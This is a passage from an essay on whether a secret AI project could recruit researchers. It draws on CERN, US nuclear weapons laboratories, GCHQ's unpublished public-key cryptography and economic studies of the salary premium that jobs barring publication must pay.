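Even if no physicists left during the hold, that would be weak evidence that they can do without publishing. They knew the hold came from a quarrel and would probably end. They also ran little risk of someone else publishing first, because only the other LHC collaborations had comparable data, and they had stopped publishing too. An AI researcher whose employer held back papers for a year would not have that protection. At CERN, researchers on short contracts were the most exposed. A one-year hold could delay half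 the papers a postdoctoral researcher would produce in a two-year job.

In December 2023 the CERN Council, which represents the member states' governments, decided not to renew its cooperation agreement with Russia. Work with Russian institutes ended when the agreement expired on 30 November 2024, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Scientists at those institutes stood to lose the machine, their colleagues and their place on the author list at once. If some of them changed employer to stay, their moves would not show which of the three they valued most.

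### The limits of a single case

CERN has had the same publication rule throughout its existence, so there is no earlier, closed period to use for comparison. Its membership grew from 12 states to 22 by 2018, but an unchanged rule cannot explain the timing of that growth. CERN's machines changed over those years, and European politics changed even more. Comparing CERN with other particle physics laboratories would not help much either, since civilian laboratories in the field generally publish too.

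The founders also chose CERN's subject partly because governments would lose little by allowing open publication. They left out reactors and fission, where governments had secrets to protect, and kept a field with few direct military uses. Physicists who cared strongly about publishing could then choose that field, while others went into reactor or weapons work. CERN's staff and users may therefore value openness more than physicists in general do, so it would be a mistake to assume that every scientist a government might want to hire shares their preferences.

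CERN's history shows that governments can jointly run a large laboratory for seventy years under a duty to publish, and that first-rate scientists will come to it. But that history can't be used to estimate how many of them would have stayed away from a closed laboratory, or what salary would have changed their minds. A better test would be a laboratory that offered physicists rare machines but forbade them to publish. Several governments were already running such laboratories when CERN's founders met.

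## How weapons laboratories recruit under secrecy

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, began hiring physicists for secret work in 1943, ten years before CERN had a treaty. It still hires them, as do Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two US nuclear weapons laboratories. A laboratory can therefore recruit for generations despite secrecy. The number of recruits these laboratories have lost to secrecy is harder to determine, because they have also offered good substitutes for publication and allowed their researchers to publish a great deal.

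### The terms physicists refused in 1943

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the first director of Los Alamos, spent the first three months of 1943 crossing the country in search of staff, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Most of the people he wanted already had important work and needed a good reason to leave it, but security rules limited what he could tell them. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* calls recruiting "extremely difficult".

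The best-documented objection was to the army. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb programme, wanted a military laboratory with the scientists as commissioned officers. Isidor Rabi, who would later propose regional laboratories for Europe, and his colleague Robert Bacher refused to join on those terms, according to Caltech's *The Manhattan Project*. Neither thought a military environment suited research. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, says that Groves and the government science adviser James Conant then wrote a letter at Oppenheimer's request. In it, they explained that the secret work had the president's authority and promised that the laboratory would remain civilian through 1943.

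Bacher came but at the same time submitted a resignation that would take effect when the army took over. Rabi stayed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked for Los Alamos as a consultant. *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost* describes both decisions and reports that the compromise made Oppenheimer responsible for keeping his civilian staff's work secret. The scientists had bargained over who would command them and won, but none of these accounts records a similar ultimatum over publishing.

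Nuclear physicists may have accepted secrecy at Los Alamos partly because they would have had trouble publishing anywhere else. *Time* reported during the war that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, and that national scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all US scientific publications. The *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, had so little new research to print that it came out once a month instead of twice.

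Recruits could also expect to publish some of their work later. Glenn Seaborg's group at the University of California, which discovered plutonium in December 1940, submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to the review journal Inference. The group still received credit for its work, though late. Physicists who thought secrecy would end with the war were accepting something closer to a publication delay than to permanent classification.

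Groves favoured compartmentalization, but Oppenheimer gave scientists an audience inside the laboratory by holding a regular colloquium where members of different divisions discussed the laboratory's problems. A photograph in *Here's your damned organization chart* shows Enrico Fermi, Richard Feynman and Oppenheimer at an early session. Few university seminars could have matched that audience, and a young physicist who spoke well there could earn both respect and expert criticism. The colloquium could not give anyone a public record, but its members would be able to vouch for one another when they returned to universities.

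### Why they left, and who replaced them

Many of the senior scientists left soon after Japan's surrender in 1945, among them Oppenheimer, Fermi and Hans Bethe, who had headed the Theoretical Division. Their departures are poor evidence about the effect of secrecy because so much else changed at once. The war that had justified the work was over, and universities were hiring. Some scientists did not want to build more bombs. Los Alamos was also remote, with temporary housing and unpaved streets.

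Once physicists elsewhere could publish again after the war, those who stayed at Los Alamos gave up more by working in secret. They also lost the prospect of an early end to the restrictions. The atomic energy bill that went to Congress in 1945 would have let the government withhold only information that it had specifically classified. The act that President Truman signed in 1946 instead made nuclear information secret until an official cleared it, which APS's *Secrecy and Physics* calls "born secret".

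Comparing open and classified jobs within one laboratory would remove some of these complications. A physicist who takes an open research job at Los Alamos but refuses a classified one has accepted the employer, the town and much the same pay. The physicist might still be objecting to weapons rather than secrecy. That is more likely if the same physicist would willingly do classified work on detecting other countries' nuclear tests.

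One peacetime solution was to hire academics for the summer. Inference reports that Francis Low, a leading theorist of his generation, came to Los Alamos in 1957 and went to Nevada to watch bomb tests. A summer consultant could keep a university post and publish for the rest of the year. The laboratory got people who might never have taken a permanent job there, but only for a few months at a time.

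Permanent staff at Los Alamos and Livermore also had a link with academic life, because the University of California ran both laboratories for the government and employed their scientists. Brown (1989), in *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research*, argued that university employment protected them from political pressure. He gave the example of Roy Woodruff, who led weapons design at Livermore. In 1983 Woodruff told the *Washington Post* that the evidence did not settle whether the Soviet Union had broken a treaty limit on the size of nuclear tests, although the Reagan administration claimed that it probably had. By Woodruff's account, the energy secretary woke him with a call at 5:30 a.m. to ask how he dared oppose the administration, but apologized when Woodruff replied that he worked for the university and could speak his mind.

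Brown worked at Livermore and was defending it at a conference on the ethics of military research, so he had reason to choose flattering examples. Even so, Livermore staff did contradict the government on weapons policy in print, though they could not publish warhead designs. A physicist there co-wrote an article in the journal *International Security* that found a basic flaw in plans to base MX nuclear missiles on trains, at a time when the laboratory was responsible for developing the missile's warhead.

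### Open research beside the secret work

The National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999) estimated that perhaps 70 to 75 percent of the work at the three laboratories was unclassified. It also reported that the laboratories attracted scientists by letting them do open research that kept up the skills needed for classified work.

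Suppose a laboratory hires a materials scientist to study how metals change under radiation. She publishes in ordinary journals and speaks at conferences. The laboratory also needs someone to judge whether the metal parts in old warheads are still sound, so it obtains a security clearance for her and asks her to spend a day a week on that work. She may later move to three days. She never has to choose between a public career and a secret one, and if she leaves, her list of publications has no gap.

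A postdoctoral post is a natural first step towards weapons work. It lasts two or three years, which gives the researcher time to publish and meet the people who do classified work, and lets the laboratory judge the researcher before offering a permanent job. Citizenship limits how many postdocs can move to weapons work. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), which Congress set up to plan recruitment for the weapons programme, reported that this work required American citizenship. Foreign students made up 33 percent of US graduate enrolment in mathematics and more than 40 percent in electrical engineering. If a laboratory's mathematics postdocs had the same mix, only 67 in every 100 could move to weapons work without changing citizenship. If half of those did, the laboratory would need about three postdocs doing unclassified research for each weapons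 scientist it gained.

Secrecy can cost an employer money that doesn't show up in salaries. A laboratory may pay a weapons physicist no more than a university would, but spend heavily on open research that keeps the physicist from leaving. Weapons scientists also need the results of that research, so recruitment doesn't explain all of the spending. The Energy Department's laboratories carry out only 1 to 2 percent of the world's research and development and have to draw on the rest.

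Staff who do both classified and open work need someone to decide which results they can release. In the early atomic energy programme, scientists themselves settled conflicts between security and openness, according to Manley's *Secret science* (1950), an article for authors who had waited "helplessly" while their papers went through declassification. Reviewers who do not understand the physics may have to hold back a whole paper because they cannot identify the one paragraph that gives something away. Los Alamos National Laboratory later printed a notice in its reports, including *Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos*, that it "strongly supports academic freedom and a researcher's right to publish".

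Open publication can decline even if the secrecy rules stay the same. Livermore's scientists published about 1,400 peer-reviewed articles in 2005 and about 800 in 2010. Between those years, a consortium led by a private company took over the laboratory, many people lost their jobs, and the government stopped counting papers when it evaluated the managers. A candidate who wants to publish therefore has reason to ask whether managers benefit when their staff write papers, as well as whether the rules allow it.

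### Building a reputation inside the fence

Researchers whose main work was secret needed a way to earn respect without publishing it openly. Westwick's *Secret Science* (2000) describes how the national laboratories created a "classified community" of secret conferences, secret publications and interlocking committees, which took over many functions of open science. Reports established who had done the work, conferences gave researchers an audience, and committee members from other laboratories could tell their own colleagues about work that impressed them. The community was also large. According to a 2023 editorial, also called *Secret Science*, secret research rivals every other major sector when measured by hours worked rather than papers published.

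Classified journals give researchers a peer-reviewed outlet for work they cannot publish openly. *Hey, You've Got to Hide Your Work Away* (Malakoff, 2013) reported the launch of the *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering*, which nobody could read or write for without a US security clearance. One of its editors, who worked at the National Security Agency, had argued alongside colleagues that sensitive research was suffering for lack of such an outlet. The journal promised qualified reviewers and an editorial board that included experts from outside government. It also asked authors for releasable titles and abstracts so that public indexes could list the papers. Authors would then have a public listing to show employers who could not read the work itself.

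A designer's standing also depended on senior colleagues. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise found wide agreement that a new weapons designer needed to work with experienced ones for at least five years before working independently. Until the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, designers could also prove themselves with a successful test, which gave more decisive proof that an idea was right than most journal referees can.

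Secrecy may even bind people to the laboratory. In his book on Livermore, quoted in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Working with Secrets*, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson found that secrecy set scientists apart as "a privileged but somewhat isolated elite" and taught them loyalty to the group. They also enjoyed inventing things without needing to please academic or corporate bureaucracies, according to a review of the book in MIT Technology Review. Brown similarly said that his colleagues valued difficult physics, excellent facilities and people, great responsibility, and the sense that they were helping to protect the country.

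People in such a community may also stop thinking about papers. In the 1990s, scientists at a US Army laboratory accidentally created a virus strain that resisted a potential treatment, and decided to destroy the strain. David Franz, a former commander of the laboratory, told Malakoff that he had heard nobody suggest getting a *Science* or *Nature* paper out of it. The laboratory had either changed what its scientists wanted or attracted people who already cared less about publishing.

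Other weapons scientists were much less content. *Working with Secrets* also quotes Debra Rosenthal's 1990 book of interviews at Los Alamos and Sandia, in which many scientists said classified work had cut them off from mainstream research. Some academics refused to send them preprints. A young weapons designer at Los Alamos complained that nobody reviewed his group's work: "There's no jury." He thought his colleagues mistook the physics of 1955 for the state of the art. The Los Alamos Study Group, which chose these passages, is critical of the laboratory, but the passages suggest that secret conferences and journals did not reach everyone who needed them.

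Rosenthal's interviews also give reason to doubt that low staff turnover means scientists don't mind secrecy. The scientists interviewed could not list classified projects on a public résumé, and researchers elsewhere gradually heard less about their work. One man said, "The longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is ..." Secrecy can therefore help a laboratory keep its staff even while making recruitment harder. If 5 percent of a closed laboratory's staff leave each year and 10 percent of an open laboratory's do, the closed one may be the better employer, or its staff may have fewer places to go.

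### Uncredited at GCHQ

Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, lost an unusual amount of credit because their work was secret. In the 1960s two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which often meant sending a courier. James Ellis realized that they could avoid this if the recipient took part in the coding. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, compares the idea to a padlock. The recipient gives out open padlocks to anyone who wants to send a locked box, and keeps the only key.

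Ellis proved in an internal report of January 1970 that such a system was possible, but he could not find the mathematics to make it practical. Clifford Cocks found it in November 1973. In his scheme, the recipient chooses two large prime numbers and gives out their product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but only someone who knows the two primes can unscramble it, and finding them from a large enough product is extremely hard. Malcolm Williamson soon found a different method. Singh says each man took less than an hour to solve the problem once he had heard it, although the agency had been stuck on it for almost four years. A published paper might have reached someone like Cocks sooner.

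Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. In April 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described essentially the same scheme as Cocks, about three years and four months after his report. GCHQ kept Cocks's work classified for 24 years. If it had released the work after three years, he would still have been the first to publish the scheme.

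Singh argues that by the mid-1980s there was nothing left to protect. GCHQ was about to reveal the story in 1987 but held back after a retired intelligence officer, Peter Wright, published embarrassing memoirs. Cocks made the announcement in December 1997, a month after Ellis died at 73. Public recognition had already gone to the American researchers, according to ETHW's *Milestone-Proposal:Invention of Public-key Cryptography*.

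Credit mattered inside the agency as well. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* (1987), Ellis explained that cryptographers work in closed communities so that they have enough professional contact to maintain quality. He described his classified reports as "published" and listed them with dates, as an academic would. He also complained that people often credited him with one of Williamson's methods because he had explained it so many times, and he asked to set the record straight. Researchers can therefore dispute who was first even when their work is secret.

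GCHQ made little use of the discovery. It judged Cocks's scheme too expensive at the time, according to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the security specialist Schneier argues that GCHQ never understood what it had. When Ellis met Diffie in 1982, Ellis told him "you did more with it than we did", according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*. Scientists who want to see their ideas used may mind this more than losing the credit.

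The effect on recruiting is impossible to trace. What happened to Cocks was secret until 1997, so before then no candidate could have turned GCHQ down because of it, and applicants did not know about the best example of what they might be giving up.

### What official reviews found

In 1999, the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise reported that essential staff in the weapons programme consistently put job security, challenging work and benefits among their top three concerns. None of the commission's twelve main findings was about classification or publishing. The commission was concerned about an ageing workforce, employees' doubts about the future of their jobs and facilities, and strong competition for technical staff. Students often hadn't heard of the laboratories, or thought they had no interesting design work to offer.

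The commission's staffing figures are weak evidence of how secrecy affected recruitment, because managers across the weapons complex were shrinking the workforce after the Cold War by cutting hiring and paying people to retire early. Between 1993 and 1996, the weapons divisions at Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers and lost more than 400. More than 60 percent of the nuclear designers at Los Alamos and Livermore were between 50 and 65, but the laboratories had barely tried to hire young people, so there is no way to know how many would have refused.

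By contrast, a National Academies committee considered openness essential to hiring the best scientists. It warned that too many restrictions on open work would make them harder to attract and keep, because life "behind the fence" was less productive and unattractive to most top researchers. The committee based this warning on its members' experience and a two-day symposium, and did not report how many people had refused jobs or left. It was also arguing against proposals, made after alleged Chinese espionage, to restrict contact with foreign scientists, so it had reason to stress the harm restrictions would do.

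Both could be right, because they were describing different people. The commission surveyed people who had already accepted secrecy and stayed, and the weapons programme included many engineers and technicians with less need to publish than research physicists. Suppose 50 of a laboratory's 1,000 staff are leading researchers, and all 50 care most about publishing. In a survey of the whole staff, only 5 percent would put publishing first, even if those 50 made most of the important discoveries.

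After an espionage investigation at Los Alamos and the temporary disappearance of two hard drives with weapons data, the Energy Department imposed new security rules on all its laboratories, including those that did no secret work. A third review, by the Commission on Science and Security under the former deputy defence secretary John Hamre, reported in 2002 that the department's policies risked undermining its security and compromising its science. The commission's director, Witkowsky, wrote in *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security* that badly designed procedures were damaging creativity. In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Hamre reported lower morale, especially at the weapons laboratories, and warned that the government could lose top scientists even from its unclassified laboratories.

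The scientists resented rules that seemed arbitrary, but the commission found none who thought it unimportant to protect national security information. Most of its remedies would make the rules narrower and clearer. It wanted the department to drop the vague label "sensitive unclassified" information and use lie detectors sparingly when screening staff, and it wanted the government to reaffirm that fundamental research is generally exempt from security controls. Hamre compared the secret work to small "islands" in an "ocean" of open science, and advised guarding the islands well instead of trying to guard the ocean. According to the American Institute of Physics, the department said it had begun to carry out 39 of the 45 recommendations.

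The Hamre commission, like the National Academies, warned of losses without measuring them, and the laboratories do not seem to have declined badly since. A National Research Council committee called their science and engineering "healthy and vibrant" but saw problems that could erode their quality (*New report reviews science and engineering quality at national security laboratories*, 2013). An internal report that year found low morale among Livermore's weapons staff and attributed it to fewer resources and more work (Aftergood, *Nuclear Weapons Scientists Are Sad*, 2013).

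### What carries over to AI

In peacetime, weapons laboratories have rarely asked scientists to do only secret work, although they are sometimes cited as proof that scientists will work in secret. About three-quarters of the work at the weapons laboratories was open in 1999, so an AI project that banned all publication would be stricter than Los Alamos was then. The project would have to rely heavily on its mission, colleagues and equipment to attract researchers. Los Alamos has not relied on them so heavily since the Second World War, when its recruits had few chances to publish elsewhere.

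AI researchers would find it harder than weapons scientists do to separate open work from secret work. The National Academies were able to recommend tight secrecy in some areas and openness in others because weapons secrets lay mainly in detailed designs and manufacturing know-how. A physicist can publish for years on how metals age without revealing how a warhead works. AI safety research overlaps with capabilities research much more than research on aging metals overlaps with warhead design, so fewer AI papers could be published safely.

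Someone who wants to design American nuclear warheads has to work for one of a few government laboratories, whereas a researcher who wants to work on the most capable AI models can choose among several companies. The weapons laboratories faced some competition of this kind in the 1990s, when computing companies were bidding for the same graduates. Starting salaries for computer science graduates rose by 12 percent in 1998, and programmers were the only group for whom the laboratories had already faced full market competition.

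Woodruff's phone call may be the most useful precedent for safety researchers. The government paid for his work and classified much of it, but he could contradict the energy secretary in a newspaper because a university employed him. Safety researchers also produce findings that their funders may not want to hear. If a joint AI project employed them directly, they would have to rely on managers who might prefer them to keep quiet.

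## What researchers give up in pay in order to publish

Warhead designers have few possible employers, so salaries at the weapons laboratories are a poor guide to how much extra an employer with competitors must pay scientists to accept secrecy. Economists have tried to estimate that amount by studying scientists who could choose between jobs that allowed publishing and jobs that didn't. The best-known estimate, from Stern's survey of biologists in 1998 and 1999, is that firms that allow publishing pay 25 percent less, but it depends on about ten job offers. A later survey found that many scientists would give up publishing without extra pay. Studies of AI researchers have found much larger differences in pay, but the jobs they compared differed in far more than their rules on publishing.

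### Why an open firm might pay less, or more

Stern considered two reasons for a firm to let its scientists publish. The first, which he called the preference effect, is that scientists may accept a lower salary because they enjoy belonging to a wider research community. The second, the productivity effect, is that the firm may profit because scientists who take part in open science hear about discoveries earlier and can judge them better. Scientists who could get an offer from another open firm may bargain for a share of that profit, in which case openness would raise their pay.

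His wage equation combines the two effects. In slightly simplified notation, it is

*w* = *aB* + *a*(*fG* − *T*)*S*

Here *w* is the salary and *a* is the scientist's ability, which is 1 for an average scientist. *S* is 1 if the firm allows open science (an open firm) and 0 if it doesn't (a closed firm). *B* is what an average scientist's work is worth to a closed firm. *G* is the extra value an open firm gets from an average scientist, *f* is the fraction of *G* that the scientist wins in bargaining, and *T* is the salary an average scientist would give up for openness. Open firms pay less than closed ones if *T* is larger than *fG*, and more if *T* is smaller.

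Suppose that *B* is $100,000, *G* is $20,000, scientists receive half of *G*, and *T* is $30,000. A closed firm then pays an average scientist $100,000, and an open firm pays $100,000 + $10,000 − $30,000, or $80,000. The scientist is still better off in the open job, because they give up $20,000 in pay for something worth $30,000 to them. The closed firm would have to offer $110,000 to be equally attractive. The gap between market salaries, here $20,000, can therefore be smaller than the extra pay a scientist would need to give up publishing, here $30,000.

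Abler scientists gain more from being allowed to publish because they are more often first to a discovery, and firms gain more from sending them to conferences. Firms that expect to hire abler people therefore have more reason to be open, so any simple comparison of salaries is misleading. In the example, an open firm whose scientists are 30 percent abler than average pays them $104,000, while a closed firm with average scientists pays $100,000. An economist who saw only the two salaries would conclude that openness raises pay, although each of the abler scientists could have earned $130,000 at a closed firm.

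### Several offers to the same person

To avoid this distortion, Stern compared the offers that one person received at the same time. The person's ability is the same in each, so it cannot explain why one salary is higher. A formal offer also legally binds the employer, which makes it better evidence than an advertised salary. Statistical controls could not have removed the distortion, because everyone in the market had a PhD and little else on paper distinguished the best. Following people who changed jobs would not have worked well either, because they may have moved after a bad match.

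He surveyed biologists looking for permanent research posts, recruiting them among postdoctoral researchers at four American institutions, at two job fairs and through résumés on a website. The survey reached 107 people with 223 offers. After he excluded jobs outside research and people with a single offer, 66 biologists with 166 offers remained, and he could use 123 of those offers to study salaries. The average salary was about $62,000. The offers came from established companies, start-ups, medical centres, universities and government laboratories.

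Stern measured differences in the natural logarithm of salary, so an estimate of −0.27 means that an open employer pays e^(−0.27), or 76 percent, of what a closed one pays. The last two columns below show his estimates as the pay premium at a closed employer, with a rough margin of error.

| Offers compared | Effect of permission to publish on log salary (standard error) | Premium at a closed employer | Approximate 95 percent range |
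|---|---|---|---|
| All offers, whoever received them | 0.03 (0.18) | −3% | −32% to 38% |
| Offers to the same person | −0.27 (0.11) | 31% | 6% to 63% |
| Same person, adjusted for employer type, bonuses, stock options and promotion prospects | −0.18 (0.10) | 20% | −2% to 46% |
| Same person and adjustments, non-academic jobs only | −0.14 (0.08) | 15% | −2% to 35% |
| Same person, adjusted for other research conditions | −0.06 (0.11) | 6% | −14% to 32% |

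Stern found no link between publishing and pay in the raw offers, but he found a large one when he compared each person's offers with one another. His equation predicts this pattern if more able scientists get more open offers. His headline figure of 25 percent is rounded from the second row. He described it both as a discount at open firms and as a premium at closed ones, but the two percentages differ. A biologist who could earn $100,000 at a closed firm would earn $76,000 at an open one, which is 24 percent less. The closed firm pays 31 percent more than the open one.

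### About ten closed offers

Biologists reported whether they would be allowed to publish for 116 offers, and 91 percent of those offers allowed it, leaving only about ten that did not. The comparison of offers made to the same person uses only biologists who had both kinds. There can be at most about ten of them, so a single high-paying firm that didn't allow publishing could have changed the result noticeably.

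The estimated premium also shrinks, to about 15 percent and only marginally significant, when the comparison is limited to non-academic offers. This comparison is fairer because university jobs differ from company jobs in many ways besides publishing. It is also the most relevant one for a government deciding how to run a laboratory, since recruits would compare the laboratory with companies as well as universities.

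The last row raises a different problem, which is that firms that forbid papers may restrict scientists in other ways too. Stern asked whether each job would let the biologist continue an existing project, how strongly it encouraged publishing, and whether it had the latest equipment. When all of these are included in the same calculation, the effect of permission to publish nearly disappears, while permission to continue a project still lowers log salary by 0.17 (standard error 0.06). Stern thought he could not separate the effects of permission and encouragement to publish. But the biologists may have been giving up salary mainly to choose their own work. His ranking data also suggest this, since only 16 of the 53 people who ranked their offers put the best-paid job first for freedom to choose projects.

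Later theorists treated his result as evidence about control over the choice of research problems. *Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015), a set of lecture notes by the economist Heidi Williams at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein in which companies direct their scientists and universities let them follow their own interests. If a scientist would need an extra $40,000 a year to work on the company's choice of problem instead of a preferred one, and the two choices differ half the time, the company must pay $20,000 more than a university. A closed AI laboratory that assigned its researchers' projects might have to pay this kind of premium even if it lifted every restriction on papers.

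Williams also points out that the preference effect could reflect career plans rather than taste, since a biologist may accept less now in the hope that a publication record will bring higher pay later. If that is the main reason, an employer could replace papers with another kind of proof of ability, or with a guaranteed job at the end. The version of the study Stern published in 2004 has a somewhat smaller main estimate, −0.19, which Williams reads as a discount of about 20 percent.

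For biologists in the late 1990s, a pay premium of 15 to 30 percent for jobs that barred publishing is plausible, but so is one close to zero. A rich employer could afford to staff a closed laboratory even at a 30 percent premium.

### Asking scientists to name a price

Scientists differ more in how much they value publishing than an average shows, and an employer that doesn't let researchers publish can recruit those who mind least. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to enter the job market. More than a third of those most likely to seek industrial research jobs would give up publishing without extra pay, while others would not give it up for almost any salary.

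Sauermann and Roach explain their method most clearly in an earlier account of the research, *The Price of Silence*. They asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept for industrial research jobs that differed only in their opportunities to publish. The difference between a person's two answers, with and without publishing, is the extra pay that person would need to give it up. This removes the main weakness of Stern's comparison, because a hypothetical firm can ban papers without restricting anything else.

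The premium an employer must pay to ban publication depends on how many people it needs. Suppose that of 100 suitable candidates, 35 would accept a ban for no extra pay, 45 would want 20 percent more and 20 would refuse at any salary. A laboratory that needs 30 people can ban papers at no cost, provided it can identify the candidates who don't mind. One that needs 60 must offer the 20 percent, and must pay it to all 60 if it wants equal salaries for equal work. One that needs 90 can't fill all its posts, whatever it pays. Managers at the three laboratories would therefore report very different costs of secrecy, even though they recruit from the same population.

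This makes Stern's result harder to explain. Only about 9 percent of the offers in his sample barred publication, so closed firms could have hired entirely from the third of scientists who would accept secrecy without extra pay, and should not have had to pay more. Stern's biologists, many of them from leading institutions, may have cared more about publishing than most PhD candidates do. Firms may also have been unable to tell who cared, and so paid everyone enough to satisfy those who did. The closed firms may have had other drawbacks. With so few closed offers, the premium could also be partly chance.

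In the 2014 survey, candidates who considered themselves highly able and those who trained at top institutions put a higher price on publishing. They also cost more to hire when the job allowed publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2011) write in *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, a working paper based on the life scientists, that abler people are no cheaper than others at a firm that allows publishing but cost more at one that does not. A laboratory that began to allow publishing could therefore avoid this extra cost for its best recruits, but should not expect to get them at a discount.

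That only partly supports Yoshua Bengio's claim that the strongest researchers avoid closed workplaces, because candidates rated their own ability, and confident people may ask for more of everything. Similarly, in Stern's data, the biologists to whom employers offered higher salaries, other things being equal, were somewhat more likely to accept jobs that allowed publishing. The correlation was 0.24, and he called the analysis preliminary. Sauermann and Roach concluded that a firm can save money by hiring scientists who care little about papers, but may end up with a weaker staff.

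Candidates who wanted recognition from their peers or hoped to contribute to society would give up more pay to publish, while those who cared more about money would give up less. Some life scientists seemed to regard publishing as a burden, so a company that wanted papers from them, perhaps to build its reputation, might have to pay them extra.

A scientist who accepts lower pay in order to publish may not save the employer money for long. If the scientist is publishing to get a better job, the papers will eventually lead to an outside offer, and the employer must then match it or lose the scientist. A scientist who publishes to advance knowledge does not have this reason to leave. Two scientists who start at the same salary could therefore cost the employer very different amounts over ten years.

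The main doubt about these surveys is that the answers were hypothetical. Most PhD candidates have never worked under a publication ban. Someone who says they would accept one without extra pay may regret it after three years of unpublished work, and someone who says they would refuse at any salary has not yet had to turn down a real one. Stern used real job offers but had few of them, while Sauermann and Roach had many responses, all about hypothetical jobs. The average premium therefore remains uncertain, but the surveys give good reason to think that it varies among scientists.

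### AI researchers who moved to industry

AI researchers have given up papers for far larger raises. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census Bureau data on jobs and earnings, and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019.

One study of job moves between 2004 and 2018 compared researchers who left universities for industry with similar researchers who moved from one academic job to another. Everyone in the comparison had changed employer, so a general willingness to move could not explain the differences. Three years later, those who had gone to industry were publishing about 65 percent fewer papers a year than the comparison group would suggest, and were earning 63 percent more. They also produced over six times as many patents.

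Much of the 63 percent rise in pay was for skills that had become extremely profitable, rather than compensation for publishing less. Among scientists in all fields, the corresponding rise on moving to industry was only 23 percent. The pay gap also grew at the top of the profession. In 2001 the top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry earned about $294,000 more than the top 1 percent in universities, and by 2021 the gap was about $1.5 million, after adjusting for inflation. A dislike of secrecy can't explain that growth, since nothing suggests that researchers came to value publishing five times as highly during those years.

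A fall in papers does not mean that employers banned them. In 2016, according to Yann LeCun, Facebook's AI laboratory required its researchers to publish. Some researchers who moved may have worked on products because that work paid better or interested them more. Others may have written papers that their managers refused to release. Akcigit and colleagues could count the papers that appeared, but they could not tell from their data whether a researcher was forbidden to publish or had stopped wanting to.

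The figures also leave out anyone who refused to move. The moves do show that thousands of AI researchers accepted publishing much less when the job brought more money and, in many cases, better computers. This is evidence against the claim that publication is essential for researchers in general, but it is weaker evidence about the few whom a laboratory most wants to hire.

### Papers that lead to jobs with fewer papers

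Publishing can help researchers get jobs at the companies where researchers publish less. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) tested this in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, using submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference that makes accepted and rejected papers public, along with reviewers' scores. For papers with middling scores, acceptance depends heavily on who reviews them. In 2014, a second set of reviewers at another leading AI conference rejected 60 percent of the papers the first set had accepted.

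The study followed about 18,000 people who submitted to the conference for the first time between 2017 and 2020. It compared accepted authors with rejected ones, giving more weight to rejected authors whose scores, backgrounds and careers resembled those of the accepted group. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers, about 9 points after three years.

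These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much one accepted paper adds to a researcher's expected pay. Suppose a job at a large technology firm pays $150,000 a year more than the researcher's next best option. If acceptance raises the chance of getting that job by 4 percentage points, the paper is worth about $6,000 a year. A closed employer would have to offer that much extra to someone who would otherwise have published such a paper, even if that person had no love of science. For a student, acceptance raises the chance by 9 points, so the paper is worth $13,500 a year. A second or third paper would probably add less.

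The same study found that five years after moving, researchers at the six firms were publishing about 57 percent less than those who had moved to tenure-track university posts. Their AI papers had fallen by 46 percent and their other computer science papers by 65 percent. Yet they had become relatively more likely to produce highly cited AI papers. The firms may have encouraged them to publish their best work, or may have had better computers for doing it. Some of the decline may also be an illusion, since researchers hoping for an offer might have published unusually fast beforehand.

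A researcher may therefore need papers most before joining a leading company. A student with no papers may never get a first chance, but someone who has spent five years on a famous model can get an interview without a recent paper, because the company's name partly substitutes for a publication record. If so, a closed laboratory would find it easier to recruit experienced people from well-known companies than new graduates. It could reassure graduates by letting them publish during their first few years, much as the weapons laboratories do with their postdocs.

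Having a paper accepted made male students and postdocs more likely to join the large firms. It made women more likely to get tenure-track posts but had no lasting effect on their chances of joining those firms. The careers that papers open up may therefore differ between groups of researchers, and the pay that would make up for losing those careers may differ too.

Companies also appear to use publishing to attract staff. Ahmad (2022), in *The Big Reveal*, combined 200 million job advertisements with 1.7 million papers from companies. The sudden success of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had created a shortage of qualified people, which gave them more bargaining power. Companies responded by publishing more, but only in the fields where they were trying to hire, and especially when they needed people with PhDs.

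A company that advertises for AI researchers may also publish more AI papers because it is doing more AI research. Ahmad tries to address this by using an unexpected shortage of researchers, but the breakthrough that caused the shortage also made the research more rewarding. Still, if managers thought publishing made no difference to recruits, they would have had little reason to give away more results just when their competitors were most eager for them. The finding fits LeCun's account of how Facebook recruited, and Ilya Sutskever's expectation that openness would help recruitment only for a time, since a firm that publishes because staff are scarce can stop when they are not.

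### Separating publication from the rest of the job

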